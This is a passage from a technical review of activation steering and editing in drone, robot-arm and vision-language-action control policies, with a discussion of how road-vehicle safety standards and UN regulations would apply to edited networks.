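Here r_task measures the desired behaviour, C is a weighted score for crashes and contacts, and [C > 0] is 1 if there was any contact and 0 otherwise. The steering policy receives the selected features, its recent edits and information about the task, such as the gap between actual and desired velocity.

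In the velocity task, each drone had to follow a speed and direction that changed during the flight. A separate planner produced this reference, and a filter based on control barrier functions, which keep a system within a safe set, made it feasible among the obstacles. In the formation task, two groups of four drones each had to form a square with sides of 0.5 metres. With the six distances between the drones in a group sorted from shortest to longest, and s as the desired side, the formation error is

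E = (1/6) × (Σ |d_a − s|/s over the four shortest + Σ |d_a − √2·s|/(√2·s) over the two longest)

An error of 0.28 means that distances are off by 28% on average.

| Edit | Velocity error (m/s) | Collision-free | Formation error | Collision-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Fixed vector along one SAE feature | 0.305 | 99.0% | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Smallest edit that moves a linear probe to its target | 0.294 | 99.0% | 0.315 | 95.8% |
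| Learned multipliers only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 0.276 | 99.2% |
| Learned multipliers and offsets | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.086 | 98.5% |

The paper defines the velocity error as an average over the three axes, but its reported values don't match the per-axis errors, which average 0.194 without editing and 0.057 with the full edit. The full edit reduces the error by a similar factor either way, 3.4 using these averages and 3.8 using the reported values.

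The third task added surveillance cameras, which the frozen policy had never encountered and cannot sense. The full edit cut the number of times a camera had a drone in view from about 3,597 per episode to 1,151. Where cameras covered most of the room, some drones stayed hidden by stopping short of their goals.

More than 95% of episodes remained collision-free with these edits, but collisions were more frequent. Out of 1,000 episodes, the number with a collision rose from 10 to 13 in the velocity task, from 5 to 15 in the formation task and from 9 to 45 in the camera task. Chance could explain the rise in the velocity task but not the one in the camera task. Rewarding a steering policy for something other than safety made flights somewhat less safe, even with a penalty for crashes.

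### Editing compared with retraining

Das and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy's weights on the formation reward, using the same amount of simulated flight. The formation error fell only to 0.199, compared with 0.086 for the edit, and 93.5% of episodes were free of collisions, compared with 98.5%. A policy trained from scratch did not learn to fly in that time.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning overwrote the policy's navigation skills, while editing preserved them. This fits the results, but stronger forms of fine-tuning exist, such as penalising the new policy for departing from the old one. The steering policy also receives the positions of all three teammates, whereas the frozen policy observes only its two nearest neighbours. If fine-tuning kept the original inputs, the edited policy had more information than the fine-tuned one.

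Editing all 30 values directly, without an SAE, reduced the collision-free rate to 66.6%. The results table repeats the formation error in the column for distance from the goal for this version and several others, so those distances are unreliable. In the same group's 2025 experiments, steering SAE features by hand-set amounts prevented only half of the collisions. SAE features worked well in 2026, once a policy learned how much to change each one, so the poor 2025 result was probably due to the choice of edit rather than the SAE.

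### Why fixed vectors did so little

A drone that follows a changing reference speed sometimes has to fly faster than the frozen policy would and sometimes slower. Suppose the reference is 0.3 m/s above the policy's speed half the time and 0.3 m/s below it the other half. An edit that always adds 0.1 m/s leaves errors of 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, which still average 0.3. Any other constant change between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s gives the same average. An edit that depends on the current error can remove that error entirely.

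Formation flying has a similar problem. A drone to the left of its place has to move right, and a teammate to the right of its place has to move left, but a fixed vector pushes both in the same direction.

The probe-based edit does respond to the drone's state, because its size depends on the probe's reading, but it still raised the formation error slightly. The reading can show that the square is badly shaped without showing which way this drone should fly, and the smallest change to the activations that improves the reading may not produce the right movement.

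Multipliers alone are limited in a different way, because an SAE leaves most features at zero on any given step and multiplying zero has no effect. They can strengthen a signal that is already present but cannot introduce one. This would explain why they reduced exposure to the cameras by only about 4%.

These edits differ in how they were learned as well as in state-dependence. The steering policy learned from the results of its own edits, while the fixed vector and the probe came from correlations in recorded flights. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show how much this difference can matter. They trained a simple policy to reach a goal by either of two routes and then tried to make it prefer the upper one.

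A difference of means failed for a reason that applies to any policy without memory. At the square where the routes split, the policy receives the same observation whichever route it is about to take, so the activations are identical and their difference is zero. The activations differ only after the choice, when the agent is already in a different place, so the resulting vector describes where the agent has been rather than how it chose.

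Poupart and colleagues instead built a fixed vector from the policy's gradients:

v = average of (G_t − b) ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t)

G_t is the reward that followed action a_t, b is a baseline for comparison, and the gradient is the change to the activation h that would make that action more likely. The vector therefore points towards actions that did better than the baseline and away from those that did worse. Adding it raised the probability of taking the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82, while adding the difference of means gave 0.41. The new vector covered two layers and the difference of means only one, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. In simulated football, a vector of the same kind raised completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match for a team that rarely passed, though results varied widely between matches.

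So a fixed vector can work if it comes from the effects of actions and the desired change is a constant preference, such as one route over another. Following a changing speed or holding a place among moving teammates calls for an edit that also changes. The quadrotor study doesn't show how much of its gain came from training the edit on reward and how much came from letting the edit vary. Training constant multipliers and offsets on the same reward would separate the two effects. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses feedback to adjust edits in robot-arm policies.

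### Flights on real drones

Both methods ran on the Crazyflie 2.1, a quadrotor with a small microcontroller, using networks trained only in simulation. LAE's classifier and recurrent model together have fewer than 10,000 parameters, take up less than 40 kilobytes and add under a millisecond per step. In one trial, four drones started on the four sides of an arena and had to swap places. Three hit obstacles under the unedited policy, and none did with LAE.

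Das and colleagues tested affine editing by flying the formation task. Four drones without the edit split up around an obstacle, while those with it stayed close together. All computation ran on board.

These flights show that the edits are fast enough and can still work when moved from simulation to hardware. But they are demonstrations, and neither paper gives a collision rate over repeated real flights. The drones were also given the obstacles' positions in advance, so the flights didn't test what happens when a sensor measures a distance wrongly.

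### A second controller to assure

In affine editing, the steering policy influences all four rotors at every step, so freezing the original policy's weights is less reassuring than it might seem. In the camera task, the frozen policy had no camera input, so the steering policy had to do all the collision avoidance and used the frozen policy mainly to fly the drone. An assessor would have to treat the steering policy as a learned controller in its own right.

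The limits on m and c restrict the edit but not the drone's motion. Within those limits, a feature with a value of 0.5 can rise to 5.1, and the effect on thrust depends on every later layer. Training is also sensitive to the probability distribution from which the steering policy draws its edits. Changing only that distribution reduced the collision-free rate from 98.5% to 2.6% with one alternative and to zero with another.

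Das and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee that the edited system is safe or stable. The SAE adds its own reconstruction error, so a safe way to switch off the edit would also have to bypass the SAE.

Safety is easier to assure with LAE in one respect, because it leaves the policy's activation unchanged whenever the classifier labels the state safe. Earlier tests of the policy therefore still apply to flights without edits. But LAE's recurrent model has no explicit limit on its output, and it edits the activation when the drone is closest to a crash and has the least time to recover from a bad edit.

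## Steering robot arms and other policies built on language models

Like the quadrotor policy, a vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs motion, but its backbone learned from text first, and parts of it still correspond to words such as "slow" and "low". An engineer can use those words to find which parts to edit. They can also reword the robot's instruction, so a steering method for a VLA should at least work better than rewording.

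Most methods in this area don't need a language backbone. Linear probes, SAEs and activation swaps work on any network. But naming neurons with words or reusing features found in text does require a language backbone. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes work by Khan and colleagues, who steered a VLA's gripper with an SAE trained on text.

### Naming neurons by words

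Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, edited the feed-forward layers of the backbone. Each of these layers outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_m w_m

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is its weight vector. To choose a token, a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. Häon and colleagues multiplied each w_i by the same matrix and named the neuron after its highest-scoring tokens. In the VLA π0, one neuron's top tokens include "tough", "strength" and "toughness". In the quadrotor policy, the corresponding matrix produces four rotor thrusts, so multiplying a neuron's weights by it could show at most which rotors the neuron speeds up.

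Many of these names remain after robot training. The researchers sampled ten neurons from each of 18 layers in π0 and in PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0 was built from. They checked whether at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens shared a pattern, and found such patterns about equally often in both networks. Some patterns were unrelated to meaning, such as a list of variable names from computer code.

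Häon and colleagues tested whether neurons with labels such as "fast" and "slow" affect movement by setting groups of them to a fixed value. They ran OpenVLA ten times on each of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The gripper's displacement was 27.7% larger on average with "fast" neurons raised than with "slow" ones raised. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison showed a negligible difference, apparently in the wrong direction. The researchers measured displacement rather than task success, so a gripper that overshot its target would also have scored well.

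They then tested a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling the variation. Increasing the activation of six "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy lower than in any other condition, with ten runs per condition. Increasing the activation of "high" neurons or six random neurons made little difference. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating the "low" neurons.

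The speed test gave similar results, with "slow" neurons producing the smallest movements. But in this test the arm executed only the unedited policy's actions, and the researchers calculated what each edited version would have done at the same moments. The height test is therefore the study's only closed-loop evidence on hardware. The demonstrations for that test included low, medium and high lifts, so the edit selected a behaviour the policy had already learned.

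### Feature-observability and feature-controllability

Buurmeijer and colleagues define when their probe-based edits should work. Here a "feature" is any measurable property ξ of the robot's trajectory τ, such as how high it lifts an object or which object it picks up. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function f recovers it from the layer's average activation x for every input:

f(x) = ξ(τ)

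It is controllable to a target set C if a single function g, applied to the layer's activations for every input, always leads to a new trajectory τ̃ with

ξ(τ̃) ∈ C

In practice, neither condition holds for every input, so Buurmeijer and colleagues report how accurately a probe reads the feature and how often the edited robot's behaviour falls in C.

Whether a robot's choice can be read from its activations, and whether editing them can change that choice, can both vary during a task. Early on, the activations may not yet show whether the robot will grasp a mug by the handle or the rim. Once it has gripped the rim, it is too late to change the grasp by editing the activations.

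The researchers compared two kinds of VLA. OpenVLA and π0-FAST output actions as tokens, while π0 and π0.5 have an action expert that refines random numbers into movements, a process called flow matching. Probes could read the robot's state from both kinds, explaining 81–100% of the variance in the gripper's position and 53–99% in its orientation.

Upcoming actions were harder to read in every policy. For the π policies, action scores were about a third lower on DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings, than on LIBERO. That gap was larger than any between the two architectures.

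The high scores for position on the π policies may partly reflect their inputs, which can include the arm's measured position. OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction, so its activations can contain the position only if the network infers it from those inputs.

Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the output gradually in both π0 and π0-FAST for all six continuous parts of the action. The gripper's opening and closing responded less regularly. The closed-loop tests used only π0.5, so they don't show whether one architecture is easier to control than the other over a whole task.

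In four of these tests, Buurmeijer and colleagues compared their edit with a reworded instruction and with Häon and colleagues' named neurons:

| Wanted behaviour | No edit | Reworded instruction | Named neurons | Probe-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation, 100 runs) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle (real arm, 50 runs) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
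| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (real arm, 50 runs) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real arm, 50 runs) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The probe-based edit did best every time, but it used more information. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to labelled runs of the unedited policy, whereas naming neurons needs no labels. A comparison with random directions would have been useful, especially for the two object choices, where the unedited robot was close to 50%.

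In another test, the robot had to lift an object less than 10 cm or more than 20 cm. The probe-based edit greatly increased how often it stayed within these limits. Clipping the commanded movement also worked well, though the lower limit needed a 4 cm margin. Clipping is probably the better choice for an engineer who only wants to limit height or speed, because that rule is much easier to check. Activation edits are more useful for controlling which object the robot chooses or how it grasps it, because those choices are hard to express as a limit on the next movement.

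### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang wanted to know whether a VLA acts on its instruction and the objects in view or replays a route from training. They recorded activations from a successful run of task A, then copied them into the policy at each step t while it attempted task B:

H_t(B) ← H_t(A)

They tried this on five vision-language-action models. They scored each step by comparing the edited action with the actions for A and B, ignoring near-ties.

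| Policy | Runs | Action closer to the injected task | Completed the assigned task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the measure. For X-VLA, 60% of steps were near-ties. For GR00T, the rate fell from 57.0% to 6.7% when the researchers compared gripper velocities instead of actions.

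They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, where the two tasks were putting a toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The injected task replaced the assigned one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random activations of the same size did this in 1 of 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still closed its gripper at the old position in all 50 runs.

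Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that VLAs learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, but their injection experiments are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In π0.5, the researchers replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with recorded ones, at every action position and every step. Very little computation follows those layers, so this is close to replaying the recorded movements. Replayed movements would go to the object's old position even if the policy could adjust to a moved object. Without the injection, the policy did go to the moved object.

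Tests of unedited policies provide better evidence. Grant, Zhao and Wang cite a benchmark on which success rates fell to 0% for OpenVLA and π0, and to at most 38% for π0.5, when objects were moved slightly. They also cite Quanyi Li's finding that π0 associates object names with the places where those objects appeared in demonstrations. The CoinRun agent similarly learned to go to a location instead of the coin.

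### When the instruction matters

Grant, Zhao and Wang reported in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, based on more than 25,000 runs, that vision completely dominates language and that an empty instruction did no measurable harm. In the current version, which covers more than 420,000 runs, they instead report that the effect of an empty instruction depends on whether the scene already shows what to do. The scene often shows this in LIBERO's Object tasks, but the Goal tasks share one scene and differ only in what the robot should do there.

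| Policy | Object tasks, correct → empty instruction | Goal tasks, correct → empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |

SmolVLA fell from 89.2% to 0% even on the Object tasks. So vision often outweighs language, but every policy needs the instruction for some tasks.

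A policy can need an instruction without understanding it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction, so an operator can't rely on a "don't" instruction to stop such a robot. Probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in each policy's later layers, which shows that the information reaches those layers even when behaviour doesn't change.

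The language backbone seems to be the better place to change the goal. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone usually made it stall. On the LIBERO Goal tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of runs with an empty instruction. Copying in backbone activations from runs with the correct instruction raised this to 80%, with 50 runs per condition. Edits at the instruction's positions also restored the missing goal in four of the five VLAs, but random edits did not.

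### Averaging over token positions

An SAE can process each token's activation separately or first average the activations over all action tokens. Averaging takes less computing, but it can remove the difference between approaching an object, gripping it and finishing the task. Grant, Zhao and Wang inserted both kinds of SAE without editing any features:

| Policy | Success with separate tokens | Success with averaged tokens |
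|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

Averaging ruined control in two policies, made little difference in two and helped in one. In π0.5 the averaged SAE explained over 95% of the variance, another case where good reconstruction was a poor guide to behaviour. These results come from replacing the whole activation with the SAE's output. When the researchers added only the change instead, averaging no longer caused a collapse in OpenVLA-OFT.

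The way a policy represents actions also affects how well it performs with an SAE inserted. In the original OpenVLA, inserting an SAE at any layer but the last reduced success to zero. OpenVLA chooses actions from discrete bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin and affect the tokens that follow. OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous values instead, and reached 99.2% success with an SAE inserted.

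Removing a single feature had unpredictable effects. It had no effect in 92% of the concept-task combinations tested in OpenVLA-OFT, but it had no effect in only 28% of those tested in SmolVLA. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

### ACT, a robot policy without a language model

ACT is an 80-million-parameter policy that turns camera images into movements for two arms. Grant, Zhao and Wang included it as a comparison policy that doesn't use language. Unedited, it passed a cube from one arm to the other in 100% of runs and inserted one object into another in 78%.

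Masking the part of the workspace where most of the task takes place cut success to 10% and 20% on the two tasks, with 20 runs per task. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made the cube task fail every time and the insertion task fail 75% of the time. These results show only that ACT needs a clear view of the workspace. The researchers take them as evidence that vision dominates in ACT too, but ACT receives no instruction that could compete with vision.

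Copying activations between the two tasks left ACT's output bit-for-bit identical, which suggests that the edit never reached the values ACT uses to choose its actions. This test therefore can't show whether ACT would follow an injected task as π0.5 did. The quadrotor experiments are much stronger evidence that steering can work without a language model.

### Features that generalise and features that memorise

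Editing a feature is more useful if the feature means the same thing in many scenes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) sorted SAE features into general ones, which recur across tasks, and memorised ones, which belong to particular training episodes. Their classifier uses how often a feature switches on, the share of episodes in which it appears, how long it stays on and how strong it is.

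| Policy and data | Features | General features | Share that are general |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |

These counts, from Swann and colleagues' project page, combine several layers of each policy's backbone. DROID covers 1,545 tasks and LIBERO only 40, so the researchers conclude that training on small datasets increases memorisation.

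That is plausible, but the SAE may do some of the memorising. With activations from only 40 tasks, an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by assigning features to individual episodes. Motzkus and Bernhard suspected that their larger driving SAEs did this. Training SAEs on both π0.5 policies' activations for the same set of recordings would help distinguish the two explanations.

Steering general features changed behaviour in ways that matched the features' labels, and the effects held across tasks and scenes in LIBERO. Grant, Zhao and Wang report that Swann and colleagues also steered π0.5's choice of object on a real arm, using an empty instruction. This doesn't show that steering could override an instruction to pick up something else, because there was no instruction to counteract.

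*Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends the classification to world-action models, which predict both the robot's actions and what it will observe next. It divides general features into two kinds. Reactive features describe the present, such as the robot being mid-grasp, and predictive features provide evidence about later states or actions. Predictive features would be the natural place to look for early warnings.

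*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* scores features by how well they match events in the robot's behaviour. Suppressing the matching features lowered success in OpenVLA and π0.5. This drop shows that the policies depend on those features, but not that strengthening them would prevent failures.

### Steering towards success

COAST, by Miao and colleagues, is one method for making a robot complete its task more often. Grant, Zhao and Wang describe it as pushing one layer's activations towards a subspace associated with successful runs. COAST uses conceptors, which are matrices that mostly preserve the directions in which a set of activations varies a lot and shrink the others. It raised the success rates of π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5.

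This approach doesn't require knowing why a run failed. But if most successful runs began with the object in an easy position, the subspace could partly represent easy scenes. An engineer should compare successful and failed runs from the same starting positions, and also test the edited policy in cases where the unedited policy already succeeds.

Task success is also a poor measure of safety. A robot may complete its task by putting a metal fork in a blender, or fail it by refusing. If the successful runs include unsafe actions like this, steering towards success could make them more likely.

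### Hazards and unwanted goals

Most of these edits change speed, height or success. The clearest attempts to correct a hazard are Buurmeijer and colleagues' blender and oven tests. The unedited robot chose the fork in 48% of runs of the blender test and the plastic bowl in 52% of runs of the oven test. The edited robot made neither unsafe choice in 50 runs of each test. With so few runs, the true rate of unsafe choices in either test could be as high as about 6%.

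The tests ended once the robot had handled the chosen object, so they don't show whether it would have completed the blender or oven task. The researchers decided that the fork was unsafe and labelled runs accordingly, so the probe doesn't detect danger in general, and a different pair of objects might need new labels. The researchers say that their method doesn't guarantee safety and could be combined with filters on the robot's actions.

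The mug test is a milder example, since grasping the rim puts part of the gripper in hot coffee. The edited robot still grasped the rim in 26% of runs, a rate that may be acceptable for a preference but not for a serious hazard.

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also targets an unwanted behaviour, which it calls state hallucination. It compares SAE features in clean successes, failures caused by hallucination, and other failures. Some features were selectively associated with hallucination. Separating the two types of failure matters because a feature that was active in every failed run might only indicate that the robot was struggling.

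None of these experiments clearly corrected an unwanted goal. The robot that chose the fork about half the time showed no consistent preference for forks, and its instruction may have left the choice open. A stronger test would start with a policy that reliably pursues an unwanted goal.

A good way to produce one would be to train the policy with each object always in the same place. The researcher could then put the named object somewhere new and a different object in its old place. A policy that skilfully picks up the wrong object has learned the location. The researcher could fit a probe to predict which object the robot will choose, then compare an edit based on the probe with a reworded instruction and with edits along random directions. If the unedited robot chose correctly in half of the runs, 50 runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 77%. The test should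 also use objects and positions that were not used to fit the probe, because otherwise the edit might only replace one memorised location with another.

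## What road-vehicle safety standards would ask of an edited network

A carmaker could use activations in three ways. During development, its engineers could read them to find risky scenes or to support a claim about what a planner has learned. They could install a monitor that reads activations on the road and triggers a fallback. Or they could install an edit that changes the activations used to control the steering and brakes. Reading activations during development adds nothing to the car, while a monitor adds a component that can slow or stop it. An edit can change every manoeuvre, so the developer has the most to prove for that use.

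### Who approves a car

In Europe and other places that use type approval, a manufacturer needs a government authority's approval before it sells a car. The authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents, and the approval covers every car of that type. Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations under a 1958 agreement, and countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals.

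The United States uses self-certification instead. The manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve them before sale. The agency can test cars later, investigate defects and order recalls.

Standards from bodies such as ISO and UL are generally voluntary under both systems. Following one doesn't give a manufacturer the right to sell a car, but it produces much of the evidence that an authority, court or independent assessor would examine.

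The UN's regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved the new rules in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Governments then had six months from 30 July to object, according to a notice from the UN (2026), and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. (The EU AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law.)

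Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a co-chair of its drafting group (session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer of an edited planner would therefore have to make its own case that the edit is safe.

A parallel UN regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that the United States has joined. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the regulation, so it doesn't bind US manufacturers by itself. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed a rule for automated vehicles without manual controls. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and testing, and is taking comments until July 2027.

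### ISO 26262: faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3), exposure (E, from 1 to 4) and controllability (C, from 1 to 3, where 3 is hardest to control). A table then gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The table is equivalent to a sum:

S + E + C = 7 → ASIL A; 8 → B; 9 → C; 10 → D

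Lower sums require only ordinary quality management. Suppose a fault makes a driverless car run a red light. The crash could kill someone (S = 3), red lights are part of everyday driving (E = 4) and nobody in the car can intervene (C = 3). The sum is 10, which gives ASIL D, the strictest level.

By inference, an edit that can cause the same hazard needs the same level, as do the SAE and the code that inserts the edit. ISO 26262 also covers calibration data, the parameter values that engineers apply after building the software. A steering vector and its strength fit that description, so the developer would have to specify and verify them.

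The stored numbers also need protection. One flipped bit in memory can turn a vector entry of 0.5, stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, into 1.7 × 10³⁸. A checksum could detect this, and a limit on the size of the edit would reduce the harm.

ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two components built to lower levels, such as a planner and a monitor, but only if the components are sufficiently independent. A monitor that reads the planner's activations depends on the same camera and backbone as the planner, and probably the same chip. If the backbone misses a pedestrian, both can fail together. A monitor with its own sensor has a much better claim to independence.

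For tools used only in development, ISO 26262 requires engineers to consider whether a faulty tool could introduce or hide an error, and how likely they are to notice. If engineers use a probe to justify skipping tests, an error in the probe could hide a hazard, so it would need much stronger evidence than a probe they use only to add tests, which does little harm if it is wrong.

### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

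A planner can follow another car through a red light even when no part is broken, and ISO 21448 covers such hazards. In its terms, the planner's reliance on the lead car is a functional insufficiency, and a lead driver who runs the light is a triggering condition.

Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them, then try to shrink the known and unknown hazardous groups. Reading activations could help most with the unknown hazards. For example, Motzkus and Bernhard found that a lead-car feature influences the traffic-light score, which suggests a scene that a test team might not have tried. Engineers would still need a closed-loop test to show that the planner runs the light.

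An edit that corrects a known hazard can create new triggering conditions. A developer who suppresses lead-car features, for example, would have to look for scenes where the planner depends on them, such as a lead car that brakes hard. A developer who adds a monitor needs to search similarly for scenes that cause false alarms.

If the target is at most one hazardous event per million kilometres, a developer must drive about 3 million kilometres without one to be 95% confident of meeting it. A vehicle with exactly the target rate would have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of getting that far without an event. Kilometres driven before the edit count only if the developer can show that the edit would not have changed how the vehicle drove them.

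### ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop-sign detector

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It covers AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned activation monitor falls within its scope. ISO considered AI too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on how to build a safety argument for a particular project.

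Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, sets safety requirements for a network that finds stop signs in camera images. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable for the vehicle, then use that limit and the car's braking performance to derive requirements for the network. The network must detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position and rarely report a sign that isn't there.

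Hawkins then turns these into a target that developers can measure during training. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. It must do so across several levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign damage and obstruction.

The levels listed for those six factors make 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of about 30 images per combination, or less than one image of each kind of sign per combination. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images. People outside the development team create the final test data, and a log records each design decision and its reason.

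An edited network could meet these targets and still have a dangerous gap. If all signs were in view for the same length of time, a detector that found 95% of them in every frame and never found the other 5% would meet the 95% requirement. If a developer suppressed the backbone's features for printed words, as Joseph and colleagues did with CLIP, and the network stopped recognising one rare type of damaged sign, the average detection rate might barely change. So the developer should compare results for each sign before and after the edit.

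Several of the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins lists would apply to an edit even though none was written for one:

- Developers have to provide evidence of "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Activation studies could contribute here, since they can reveal a habit that ordinary tests miss.
- They have to justify that their chosen measures work, and report any part of the input space where the system meets its requirements only partly or not at all. For an edit, this would include the scenes where it has no effect or does harm.
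- They have to assess differences between the development computer and the car's hardware. An SAE trained at high precision might select different features on a chip that rounds more coarsely.

The standards apply less clearly to an SAE used only for analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on confidence in the tools that developers use to build AI models, but its scope statement excludes specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods. The developer would probably have to validate the SAE with controls like those described earlier, such as random features and ablations.

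The specification also covers cars already on the road, including periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument and re-approval of retrained models. An edit can change a network's behaviour as much as retraining does, so it should go through the same steps.

### UL 4600: the safety case

UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, including driverless cars. It sets out what a safety case should cover and calls for independent assessment, but leaves the choice of design and test methods largely to the developer. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the product is in use.

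For activation methods, the claims and the evidence against them might look like this:

| Use | Claim to support | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence during development | The feature reveals a hazard that the planner really has | The planner behaves safely in closed-loop tests of that hazard |
| Monitor in the car | Alarms come early enough for the fallback to work, and false alarms cause little harm | Cars on the road have late alarms or brake unnecessarily more often than predicted |
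| Edit in the control path | The edited planner is acceptably safe in all its permitted conditions, not only in the scenes that prompted the edit | Near misses become more common in scenes that the edit was not meant to affect |

Simple indicators can separate crashes from normal driving well. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested some on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. One, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, which gives developers a baseline for any activation monitor.

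### Whether a steering vector is a software update

UN Regulation 156 covers changes to the software of approved vehicles. In the version published by the UN (2021), software consists of "digital data and instruction", and an update is a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters". A steering vector is digital data and its strength is a parameter, so sending a new vector or a new strength to customers' cars is almost certainly a software update, although the regulation doesn't mention activations.

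It makes no difference that the network's weights stay the same. If the edited activation h feeds into a plain linear layer with weights W and bias b, adding αv gives

W(h + αv) + b = Wh + (b + αWv)

The manufacturer would get exactly the same output by replacing the trained bias b with b + αWv, which would plainly be a software change.

Only some updates need an extended or new approval. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer has to assess whether an update affects an approved system, whether it adds, alters or enables a function, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". If an update needs an extended or new approval, the manufacturer also has to change the identification number of the approved software. The regulation for the system itself, such as Regulation 185 once it is in force, determines what that approval requires.

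Applied to activation methods, these rules would probably work as follows:

- **Analysis at the developer's office:** No update takes place, because nothing in the car changes.
- **A monitor that only records data:** Installing it is an update, but it may not need new approval if it cannot affect driving.
- **A monitor that can brake, or a permanent edit:** Either alters how the car drives, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The manufacturer should expect to need an extension or new tests.
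- **An edit that is installed but switched off at approval:** Switching it on later counts as enabling a function, so the manufacturer has to assess it then.
- **An edit that is active when the manufacturer first applies:** It is part of the system under approval and needs no separate update.

The authority would have to assess a learned steering policy like the quadrotor's as part of the original system. The policy changes its edits at every step, but these changes aren't updates, because nobody installs new software.

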